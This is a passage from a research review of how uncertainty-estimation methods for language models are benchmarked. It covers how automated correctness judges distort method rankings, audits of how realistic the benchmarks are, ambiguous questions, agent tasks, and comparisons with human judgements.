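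Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect with eight uncertainty methods, seven judges, four models of about seven billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). The judges were word-overlap measures, similarity measures that compare numerical representations of the model's answer and the reference answer, and language models. The language-model judges included AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5-72B, a general model given a prompt. The ranking of the methods changed with the judge. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive under overlap and similarity judges but came last under both language-model judges. The scores of whole-answer probability, token averages and trained predictors also shifted a great deal relative to one another.

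To test which automated judges were reliable, people labelled 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each of three question sets, with four annotators per answer. The two language-model judges agreed best with the annotators. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order, was next best. Recall doesn't depend on the length of the answer, but a model can score well by listing several candidates. Most of the other overlap and similarity judges agreed poorly with the annotators, and a few showed no agreement beyond chance because their threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. No single threshold worked for every case, since the best value differed between question sets and depended on how wordy the answers were.

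Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges where possible, after checking them against human labels for each new task. They also warn against using the same model in both the judge and the uncertainty method, because the two may then make related mistakes. A trained predictor can have a similar problem if the same judge labels both its training and test answers. The predictor may learn patterns in the judge's labels, including its errors, and score higher on the benchmark for reproducing them.

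### Choosing a judge that suits the method

If the ranking depends on the judge, a researcher can improve a method's rank by choosing the judge. To measure how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 scoring methods, including answer length, was among the top three on question-answering tests. They first used an average over several language-model judges, then picked the judge and settings that most favoured each method.

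| Method | In the top three with averaged judges | In the top three with the most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (average log-probability per token) | 12.5% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, corrected for length | 56% | 67% |

Thirteen of the 14 scores gained. A researcher who tries three judges and reports the one with the clearest results could get much of this gain without intending to. The experiment does not show that anyone has chosen judges in bad faith.

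The result for answer length also complicates Santilli and colleagues' finding. Under averaged language-model judges, length ranked in the top three of 14 scores 31% of the time, compared with an average of 21% across all the scores. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, length came last under such judges. The two studies used different models, prompts and competing methods, so both results can be right. Models may ramble on questions they can't answer correctly, which would make length a real sign of error, so a length effect in a benchmark is an artefact only to the extent that the judge's mistakes produce it.

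Ielanskyi and colleagues test several remedies. The simplest is to score each method separately with several judge models and prompts, then average the scores. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and adding more than about ten brought little further improvement. Averaging reduces errors specific to one model or prompt, but it cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a bias toward a certain style of answer. Each extra judgement also requires another model call.

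A second remedy is to use tasks that software can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, where tests show whether the code works, and writing tasks with fixed constraints. They also used the writing tasks to compare language-model judges with exact labels, and most judges did badly. A text can meet all the constraints and have nothing in common with the reference text, so a judge that looks for the same meaning rejects it. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced rankings of the uncertainty methods somewhat similar to those based on exact labels. The best method also varied from task to task, so although exact checking gives reliable labels for code, a ranking obtained on code may not hold for medical or legal questions.

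Two further tests need no correctness labels. One gives the model questions it has no way to answer, and the other shuffles some of the words in the passage that a question refers to. In both cases, a good method should report more uncertainty than for normal questions. Length correction made results worse in nearly all the other tests but improved them in the shuffling test, so the two kinds of test don't measure quite the same ability. Ielanskyi and colleagues combine the results using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each comparison of two methods on one task counts as a game, and a method with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of winning the next. The ratings make large tables easier to read, but any bias in the labels used to decide the games carries over into the ratings.

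Ielanskyi and colleagues had only indirect evidence that their scores were closer to the truth, as they acknowledge. Their standard of comparison was an average of language models. A direct test needs human labels for the same answers that the automated judges mark.

### Seven methods ranked by people and by software

Ilia and Aziz (2026) ran such a test in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, after first surveying how researchers choose judges. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers for title keywords and found 600 papers from 2020 to March 2026. After reading these, they kept the 67 that evaluate uncertainty methods on generated text.

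| Judge | Papers (of 67) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 26 |
| Word overlap | 19 |
| Exact or near-exact match | 14 |
| Similarity of meaning | 11 |
| Human labels | 6 |
| Not identifiable | 7 |

Some papers in the survey used more than one judge. Only 9% of the 67 papers had people label the answers, and 14 of the other 61 checked their judge against human labels. Papers that relied on ROUGE set the threshold at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.7, a correct answer to the Paris question passes only if it is the answer word alone. Forty papers reported AUROC, the score that Santilli and colleagues analysed. The survey covers one archive, though Ilia and Aziz say that a small check of other venues gave similar results.

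The experiment used 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. Two Llama models (8 billion and 3 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (7 billion and 0.5 billion) answered each of these three sets of 100 questions, which gave 12 settings with 100 answers each. One of the two researchers labelled every answer. The other labelled two of the settings again, and their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa was 0.88 and 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

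They then ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC in each setting, first with the human labels and then with each automated judge. The methods were the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, two entropies over ten sampled answers, a measure of how rarely the samples contradict the answer, the model's stated confidence, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The judges included exact match, several overlap and similarity measures at various thresholds, Llama-3.1-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

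Ilia and Aziz sorted the judges by how well they matched the human labels, again using an F1 score. Here, precision is the share of answers the judge marked right that people also marked right, and recall is the share of answers people marked right that the judge also marked right. The next table gives simple averages of their results over the 12 settings (11 for the middle group, because one setting had no such judge). With human labels, the best method has rank 1 and the worst has rank 7.

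| Judge's F1 score | Best method: change in AUROC | Best method: rank | Worst method: change in AUROC | Worst method: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | −0.04 | 1.7 | 0.00 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.09 | 3.1 | +0.04 | 4.9 |
| Below 0.3 | −0.12 | 4.4 | +0.12 | 4.1 |

A method placed at random among seven would have an average rank of 4. With labels from the poorest judges, the benchmark therefore barely separated the best method from the worst, and on average it ranked the worst slightly higher. Individual cases were more extreme. For the larger Qwen model on TriviaQA, plain entropy ranked last with human labels but had an average rank of 1.3 with labels from the poorest judges.

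### Why the best methods lose most

A good uncertainty method gives high confidence to right answers, so when the automated judge marks one of them wrong, the method appears to have made a confident error. Labeling errors affect a poor method's score less because its confidence is more or less random. Ilia and Aziz illustrate this with six answers and a fixed confidence threshold for accepting or rejecting them. With true labels, the good method makes no mistakes and the poor one makes three. After the judge mislabels some of the answers, the good method appears to make three mistakes and the poor one four, so the gap between them shrinks from three to one.

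Part of this effect of judges' errors, which Ilia and Aziz present as newly identified, follows from Santilli and colleagues' formula for independent errors. If every distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth, a method at 0.92 loses 0.08 and a method at 0.69 loses 0.04. The ranks also have to move toward the middle, because the first method cannot rise and the last cannot fall. Independent errors cannot explain the rest of the table, because on average they never raise a score that is already above 0.5 or change the order of the methods. The gain of 0.12 for the worst methods must come mainly from errors that depend on confidence.

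How much poor judges lower a method's score may depend on the kind of method as well as on its quality. In three of the 12 settings, the best method by human labels was the probability of the answer, with or without length correction, and the poorest judges raised its score by 0.03 to 0.15. In the other nine, the best method was stated confidence, P(True) or the contradiction measure, and the poorest judges lowered its score in eight. Judges that compare wording could favour methods that measure how probable the wording is. Three settings are too few to establish this, but it would fit the idea of mutual bias.

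Chance also affects which method ranks first. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. For the larger Qwen model on ambiguous questions, the first- and fourth-ranked methods differed by only 0.03 (0.68 and 0.65). Ilia and Aziz repeated the analysis on random subsets of questions, treating methods within 0.025 of each other as tied, and found similar patterns. The contrast between good and poor judges is therefore more trustworthy than any single ranking of the seven methods.

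### What agreement with people can tell about a judge

These results broadly support Santilli and colleagues' advice. Language models and similarity measures with a suitable threshold tended to agree with people most, and judges in the top group usually ranked the best method first or second. But ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, was not always a poor judge. With a threshold of 0.1, it was one of the three best for the larger Llama model on TriviaQA, along with GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The 19-word limit at that threshold allows an answer to be a short sentence.

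Even a good judge's labels can produce a misleading ranking. In that same setting, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, the highest of the seven, but its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average under the good judges, and its average rank was 2.3. More generally, Ilia and Aziz found that judges with nearly the same F1 score, including those with scores of 0.8 to 0.9, produced rankings that differed widely in how well they matched the human one.

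Suppose that, among the five answers, one judge mislabels only the right answer with confidence 0.9 and another mislabels only the right answer with confidence 0.6. Both agree with people on four of the five answers and have an F1 score of 0.8, but the first gives the method an AUROC of 0.5 and the second gives it 1. Agreement depends on how many errors the judge makes, while AUROC also depends on the confidence of the answers it mislabels. The same judge can therefore distort the results for one uncertainty method but not for another. Ilia and Aziz plotted the errors of the three best judges and found that ROUGE-L seemed to penalise stated confidence more than the language models did, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalise the probability of the answer more.

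An overall agreement figure can also hide a language model's errors on clear cases. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people on several labelling tasks. In one collection, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed as good as a person. However, on the 58% of items where all the people gave the same label, the model disagreed with them 11% of the time. In a second collection, it disagreed on 20% of such items. The overall figure looked good because people contradicted one another on the remaining items, so an extra label could hardly do worse there. A new human annotator would also miss some of the unanimous items, so part of this gap comes from how the items were selected.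 Still, the model's mistakes on clear cases tend to be systematic, which is the kind of error that can change the ranking of uncertainty methods.

Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should validate a judge on the same comparison they will use it for. They recommend having people label some of the answers, ranking the uncertainty methods with those labels and again with the judge's, and checking whether the two rankings agree. A judge that passes for one set of models, questions and methods may fail for another, so they call it a gamble to reuse one from an earlier paper. In their data, about 100 labels per setting were enough to separate good judges from bad ones. That is a manageable number for most laboratories, and researchers can use the same labels to correct the automated score. However, 100 labels are not enough to rank methods whose true scores differ by 0.02 or 0.03.

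In these two experiments, people labeled only short factual answers from models with at most eight billion parameters. Much larger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, and the example with 900 right answers out of 1,000 suggests that judges would have to be more accurate to give the same ranking. A stronger judge may be accurate enough. Ilia and Aziz expect long answers, which can be partly right, to be at least as hard to judge as short ones, and Santilli and colleagues cite earlier evidence of length bias in the scoring of summaries.

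Human labels can also be wrong. In both experiments, annotators compared each answer with a reference. Santilli and colleagues told theirs not to use outside knowledge, so if a reference was outdated, every annotator would agree on the same wrong label. Ilia and Aziz's rules accepted an answer that contained the reference along with other claims, and annotators did not have to check those claims unless they were nonsensical. A reply that names the right drug but adds a wrong dose would count as correct, and a method would score better for giving it high confidence.

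## How far benchmark questions resemble real use

A benchmark with perfect labels would give an accurate score for the questions it contains, but that score could still be a poor guide for people who ask other kinds of question. To find out how much benchmark questions differ from those users ask, Devic and colleagues examined 40 papers that propose uncertainty methods, found through two surveys of the field. They included only papers whose stated purpose was to help users make decisions, then assessed the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers had used.

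### An audit of 22 benchmarks

Seventeen of the benchmarks test question answering or commonsense reasoning. Devic and colleagues compare this with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which only 6.3% of requests were factual questions. Fifteen benchmarks have a fixed list of possible answers, either multiple-choice options or labels such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Real users rarely supply such a list, and when they do, it may not include the right answer.

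Devic and colleagues also applied four criteria that other researchers had written for tests of AI explanations.

| Criterion | Benchmarks that meet it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Connected to a real task for which someone might use a language model | 6 |
| Connected to a real task, with realistic inputs | 5 |
| Difficult or laborious for people | 9 |
| Real task, realistic inputs and difficult | 2 |
| Bad decisions could have harmful results | 0 |

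Only one benchmark, AmbigQA, deliberately includes questions whose right answer is uncertain. Devic and colleagues also looked for tests under distribution shift, where the data a method is used on differs from the data used to fit or test it. Nineteen of the 40 papers propose methods that require fitting to data, and only 10 of those 19 tested them under such a shift.

Some of Devic and colleagues' coding is debatable. They reject TriviaQA because they think only contestants would ask a trivia question without knowing the answer, and contestants aren't allowed to use a language model. But people also look up a band's drummer or a film's year to settle an argument or finish an article. A better reason to doubt TriviaQA is that quiz writers start from the answer and add clues until only that answer fits, whereas people who need a fact often leave out a necessary detail. Kirchhof, Kasneci and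 Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, are ambiguous.

Two benchmarks meet the first three criteria, Natural Questions and a version of it called NQ-Open. AmbigQA takes its questions from the same queries but does not meet all three. Devic and colleagues also did not code either of the two medical benchmarks as high-stakes, although a wrong answer to a medical question could harm a patient. Deciding these cases differently would raise the counts by one or two, which would hardly change the overall result.

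The 6.3% figure overstates the mismatch. Many of the other requests, such as for a poem or a friendlier email, have no right answer, so a probability of being right would mean little. Factual questions probably make up a larger share of the requests for which an uncertainty estimate could help. The audit relies on surveys from 2024, but the narrow focus seems to have lasted. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research still uses single questions and answers.

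### Thresholds, typing errors and long answers

Unrealistic questions matter only if realistic ones would change how well the methods work or which works best. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 methods with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini under conditions closer to real use.

A company that filters a model's answers by confidence has to choose a threshold using questions with known answers. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds that caught a target share of the wrong answers on one set of questions, then checked what share they caught on new questions from TriviaQA. If the target was 80% and the threshold caught 60%, the error was 0.20. They averaged this error over all targets from 0 to 100%.

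With Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy and P(True), in which the model checks its own answer, both had an average error of 0.035 when the thresholds came from other TriviaQA questions. When they came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error rose to 0.073 for semantic entropy and 0.255 for P(True). Only four of the 19 methods kept their error below 0.10 in every test on TriviaQA. AUROC scores on a benchmark do not show this problem, because AUROC does not use a threshold.

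Going from mathematics to trivia is an extreme shift, and a smaller shift did not always make thresholds work worse. With GPT-4o-mini, thresholds from Natural Questions worked better on TriviaQA than thresholds from TriviaQA for 10 of the 16 methods tested. But the error of LARS, a small model trained to predict whether answers are right, rose from 0.048 with a TriviaQA threshold to 0.125 with one from Natural Questions and 0.289 with one from GSM8K. This supports Devic and colleagues' complaint about trained methods that nobody has tested under distribution shift.

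Most methods' scores hardly changed when the question contained one or two typing errors, or when three earlier questions and answers were placed before it. However, the experiment did not test questions that depend on earlier ones. In a real conversation, a user might ask about the dose of a drug and then type "and for children?"

Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation lowered the scores, though less for methods based on agreement among samples. Bakman and colleagues treat this instruction as an attack, but a company might well write something similar to make its chatbot sound helpful.

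Long answers, such as a biography of George Orwell, are harder to assess because they can be partly right. Bakman and colleagues used a language model to split such answers into single claims. Applying an uncertainty method directly to each claim worked worst. They got better results by generating a question that the claim would answer, asking the original model that question, and measuring the uncertainty of the new answer. If the new answer disagreed with the claim, they treated the claim as highly uncertain. Averaging over five questions per claim usually helped further. In a test with 50 questions from each of two collections, the methods still scored noticeably lower than on short answers.

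### Several right answers, or a missing detail

Most benchmarks assume that each question is clear and has one right answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these assumptions fail. They used *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, to produce 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer; another accepts any of several answers, such as the name of either main faction in the English Civil War; and the third leaves out a detail that anyone would need to answer it.

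Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 methods on five models. They scored each method by how much the remaining answers improve as the least confident ones are removed, up to 75% of all answers. The score is 1 for the best possible order of removal and 0 for a random order. The table shows average scores for four of the methods, with their ranks in brackets. Semantic density rates an answer by how close other probable answers are to it in meaning.

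| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 (1) | 0.39 (11) | 0.43 (8) | 0.38 (10) |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 (2) | 0.26 (16) | 0.42 (10) | 0.32 (15) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 (6) | 0.43 (1) | 0.44 (4) | 0.43 (2) |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.59 (7) | 0.43 (2) | 0.44 (5) | 0.43 (1) |

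All 16 methods did worse than in the first column when something other than a lack of knowledge could cause uncertainty, and their ranking changed. A developer who chose by the first column would pick semantic density, which is mediocre in the other three. Differences between models are not visible in the averages, and they are especially large for stated confidence. When questions had several right answers, the performance of stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but dropped sharply for Llama-3.3-70B.

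A question with several right answers makes the model look less certain than it should. If a model knows ten desert animals and is equally likely to name each, every name has a probability of 0.1. A method based on probability cannot distinguish this from a guess at a date that also has a probability of 0.1. If ten sampled replies each name a different animal, their semantic entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3, the highest possible value for ten replies, even though all ten are right.

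A missing detail has the opposite effect, making uncertainty lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The models almost never asked for clarification, but picked one interpretation and answered consistently. Goloburda and colleagues marked every such answer as wrong, which is reasonable here because annotators had checked that the questions couldn't be answered without more information. When a request is only mildly vague, the model often guesses the user's meaning correctly, so the harm in everyday use may be smaller.

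In earlier work, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that counting repeated answers across samples was more reliable than the answer's probability or the model's check of its own answer, especially for ambiguous questions. In Goloburda and colleagues' mixture of clear and unclear questions, though, a simple consistency measure scored 0.36 and the answer's probability 0.44. The models and the rules for marking answers differed, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for a new system. A separate signal for ambiguity may be more useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding one improved error prediction across models, question sets and uncertainty measures, often even when software had to guess which questions were ambiguous.

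Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the usual division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty breaks down in conversation. If a user asks when a film was released without naming a country, no amount of knowledge can settle the date, so the uncertainty seems irreducible, or aleatoric. Yet the chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict in simpler cases. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining theories disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many remain.

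They want research instead on models' ability to notice what the user has left out, ask for it, and explain in words which possibilities remain and why. A chatbot that asks too many questions will lose the user's interest, and one that asks none must guess or give a long answer that covers every case. A benchmark of single questions cannot measure this trade-off, because the exchange ends with the first reply.

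### Agents that act

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a booking by talking to the user and operating other software. Devic and colleagues left fully autonomous agents out of their audit. Oh and colleagues tested three existing uncertainty measures on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They averaged each measure over the whole exchange and checked whether the average predicted success or failure.

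| Model and setting | Tasks completed | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Many of these scores are close to chance, and stated confidence was the best measure in two rows and the worst in the other two. The last row is the least reliable because Kimi-K2.5 failed so few of the telecom tasks. Averaging confidence across steps may be part of the trouble. An agent that is sure of 19 steps and unsure whether to cancel a ticket will look confident on average, although the whole task depends on that one step. Testing this would require benchmarks that label individual steps, and Oh and colleagues found few of these for agents. They also argue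 that two familiar obstacles, the computation needed for repeated sampling and the lack of access to token probabilities, become more serious with agents.

### Large errors and small ones

AUROC treats all errors alike. In the five-answer example, the wrong answers had confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. One could be a tenfold overdose and the other a misspelt name, and AUROC would be 0.83 whichever had the higher confidence. But a user who accepts every answer above 0.5 would accept the overdose if its confidence were 0.7, and reject it if its confidence were 0.3. Errors can also vary enormously in size. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 wrote programs for a statistical task, and two of the 17 that ran had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The study examined the model's performance and did not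 test uncertainty methods.

A newer benchmark takes the size of errors into account. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models mark student work on 14 questions, in subjects from essay writing to chemistry. Each model marked each answer five times, and 14 methods estimated uncertainty from the variation among the marks or among the explanations for them. Li and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC and by the C-index, which measures whether larger marking errors come with higher uncertainty. The top five methods ranked in the same order on both scores, although the first led the fifth by less on the C-index. The test is still mild, because a mark that is off by two or three points is less serious than an error that could injure someone.

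The type of task mattered more. The best method on average was the entropy of the five marks, which needs no analysis of meaning. A version of semantic entropy that grouped the models' explanations had the lowest AUROC, whereas methods based on meaning have tended to do better in comparisons on open questions. The low score makes sense because two explanations can differ widely in content and still support the same mark. Rankings also varied more between questions than between models or styles of prompt, so a teacher could not assume the best method for chemistry answers would also be best for essays.

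Devic and colleagues recommend another realistic source, FolkTexts, which asks language models to predict facts about people from US census records. Two people with the same recorded age, job and education can have different incomes, so the right response is a probability. The paper introducing FolkTexts reports that some common ways of obtaining a model's confidence did poorly on it.

### The case for simple benchmarks

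Devic and colleagues consider the objection that their field is young and that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork for more complex evaluations. Controlled questions do have advantages. Goloburda and colleagues kept the subject of each set of questions the same, so they could trace a drop in scores to the number of right answers. Keeping the subject constant is hard to do with records of real conversations. Bakman and colleagues' results for typing errors also suggest that some unrealistic features of benchmarks do no harm.

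Some uses also have no human reader. Kirchhof and colleagues, who want chatbots to explain their uncertainty in words, accept that a calibrated number is better when another program decides whether to withhold an answer. A good benchmark score may be enough if that program will handle questions similar to the benchmark's. If the questions change, a program with a badly placed threshold may let through far more errors than its developer planned, with no reader to notice them.

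Devic and colleagues reply that the measures a field adopts early can misdirect its later work. They point to research on explaining AI decisions, which was mainly technical at first. Researchers paid more attention to users after experiments showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. Devic and colleagues regard work on uncertainty estimates as a branch of this research and expect the same lessons to apply.

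The comparison with research on explanations is a reasonable warning but weak evidence about uncertainty estimates. People can misread or overtrust either an explanation or a confidence figure that accompanies an answer. But researchers with labelled answers can measure calibration directly, whereas it is much harder to say what makes an explanation correct. The Brier score is also linked to users' losses, at least when users have no other information. Devic and colleagues cite work to support the parallel but do not measure how similar the two fields are. The history also does not show that the early technical work on explanations was wasted, or that starting with user studies would have been faster.

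Most of their recommendations do not depend on the parallel. Five of the eight need no participants:

- use more varied tasks, without fixed lists of answers
- check benchmarks against the four criteria
- study uncertainty in work such as coding, summarising and planning
- include questions with real uncertainty about the outcome
- test trained methods under distribution shift

The other three require studies with people. Devic and colleagues ask researchers to apply the work on human alignment to language models, study how displaying uncertainty affects reliance, and find out whether better calibration scores go with better decisions. Realistic tasks alone cannot answer the last question. Li and colleagues used real student work, but no teacher in their benchmark saw the uncertainty estimates or used them to decide which marks to check.

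## Automated scores compared with human judgements and users' results

We need data from people to tell whether a benchmark score predicts anything about users. Researchers in several studies have collected such data on the same questions or answers that software scored. In most of these studies, they asked people to judge text, and in a few, they measured how well people did with a model's help.

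### How similar ten answers seem to people

Methods that sample several answers rely on software to measure how similar the answers are. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared such software with human ratings. They used 50 questions from CoQA, a reading-comprehension set that pairs each question with a short story, and 50 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They left out coding questions and other prompts that participants could not easily rate. Each prompt went to one of three small open models (Gemma, Llama or Mistral), which answered it ten times.

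Each prompt's ten answers make 45 pairs. After Wu and colleagues removed duplicates, 2,938 pairs remained for the 100 prompts. They recruited 2,976 people in the United States, who each rated five pairs on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). Each pair got at least five ratings, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest, usually three. An answer's consistency is its average similarity to the other nine answers, and a prompt's consistency is the average consistency of its ten answers.

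Suppose eight of ten answers mean the same thing and the other two agree on something else. If each pair of matching answers scores 5 and every other pair scores 1, each of the eight has a consistency of (7 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 9 = 4.1, each of the other two has 1.4, and the prompt's average is 3.6.

Wu and colleagues compared the ratings with automated measures using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For single pairs, four common similarity measures had correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with people's ratings. For the consistency of whole answers, the best existing measure, the Universal Sentence Encoder, reached about 0.80. It turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Semantic entropy had a lower correlation. A combination of 16 scores based on the model's token-level outputs also reached about 0.8 without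 repeated sampling, although it had the advantage of being trained on people's ratings.

Agreement was weaker on the real chat prompts than on the reading questions. The next table gives the range of the four similarity measures for single pairs.

| Model | Prompts | Average answer length (tokens) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Reading | 19 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Llama | Reading | 19 | 0.84–0.91 |
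| Gemma | Chat | 37 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Llama | Chat | 46 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Mistral | Reading | 49 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Mistral | Chat | 134 | 0.51–0.57 |

Wu and colleagues speculate that researchers have concentrated too much on artificial test questions. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for the results in the table. Mistral wrote long answers to the reading questions, and the measures agreed with people about as poorly on those as on the other models' chat answers. With six groups and three models, the effects of length and prompt type are hard to separate. If length is the cause, a reading benchmark that lets models write full paragraphs would also show poor agreement with people.

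### Whether 0.8 is a poor correlation

Wu and colleagues conclude that existing methods typically do not match people's perceptions very well, and call for more human evaluation. *MetaFaith* (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion from lower figures. It used a language model to rate how decisive an answer sounds, found correlations of 0.64 and 0.67 with human ratings, and took this as confirmation that the automated scores were sound.

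If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.8 means that software puts two randomly chosen answers in the same order as people do about 80% of the time. This level of agreement is good enough to find the prompts on which a model is most erratic, but less reliable for comparing two answers of similar consistency, because the mistakes are concentrated in close cases.

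People's ratings also contain noise, which limits how high any correlation can go. If two separate panels rated the same answers and their scores correlated at 0.81, even a perfect measure of the underlying opinion would correlate with one panel at only 0.9, the square root of 0.81. Wu and colleagues don't report this limit for their data, so 0.8 may be closer to the maximum than it looks. The noise matters most for single pairs, which have only about three ratings each.

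Pooling different kinds of prompt has the opposite effect and raises the correlation. Participants rated pairs of reading answers about one point more similar than pairs of chat answers, so a measure can correlate better with their ratings just by separating the two sets. The Universal Sentence Encoder's correlation for pairs was 0.75 overall but averaged 0.69 within the six groups in the table.

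Even a correlation of 1 with human judgements would not show that a measure helps users. Participants compared two texts at a time, and the formula combined their comparisons into a consistency score. No participant saw all ten answers to a prompt or rated the model's overall consistency. They also did not judge whether the answers were right, so consistency has the same weaknesses as semantic entropy when a model repeats a misconception or a question has several right answers. An ordinary user sees a single answer and has to decide what to do with it. Wu and colleagues leave open how people would react to consistency scores.

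### Models' uncertainty and people's disagreement

Researchers have also studied whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people, a property they call uncertainty alignment. This differs from the human alignment of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, which concerns how often answers are right at given levels of human and AI confidence.

*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) compared models' uncertainty with people's on 2,998 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. It measured people's uncertainty by the entropy of their responses, which is highest when people split evenly between the options. For ten models with one to eight billion parameters, it computed similar entropies from next-token probabilities. The best of these measures correlated at 0.5 or higher with the entropy of people's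 responses for every model.

Yet the models chose people's favourite answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% by chance, and they ranked the options almost at random. Their answers seemed to reflect where people would disagree but not what people preferred. Part of the correlation may come from the questions having different numbers of options. The highest possible entropy rises from 0.69 for two options to 1.61 for five, and the study's entropy formula does not correct for this, so a question with more options could have higher entropy for both people and models.

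The follow-up by Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, did divide entropy by its maximum. It covered 30 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. On 8,724 preference questions, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was consistent but very weak. It was inconsistent on reading comprehension and stronger on multiple-choice general knowledge questions. When the models had to write their own answers to these general knowledge questions, as chatbots normally do, the correlation nearly disappeared. Training the models to follow instructions usually reduced their alignment with people and, on multiple-choice questions, often their calibration too.

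Moore and colleagues also conclude that the models tended to be better calibrated than people. On the multiple-choice general knowledge questions, every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure, while people's error was 0.21 to 0.23. But the researchers calculated the two figures differently. For people, they averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy on each question. For models, they grouped questions before measuring the gap, which lets errors cancel. Two questions with a confidence of 0.7 and accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average gap of 0.2 when measured separately, but a gap of 0 when grouped together. The researchers also inferred people's confidence from how much they disagreed or how long they took, because people had not stated it.

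Results from studies of text labelling are similarly mixed. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with one another more on texts that had divided human coders, and most models also changed their labels more on these texts when the prompt changed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared three models with people on two datasets. On one dataset, people agreed more when two of the models were more certain. This pattern was weaker for the third model and less regular on the other dataset. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that model uncertainty did not fully match human uncertainty in content moderation. For image classifiers, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55.

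Two sets of scores can also correlate when their levels are very different. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains that a model's uncertainty can rise and fall with people's even if, on nearly every item, the model underestimates how much they disagree. A moderation team could still use such a model to decide which posts to send to several reviewers, because the model only has to rank the posts correctly by disagreement.

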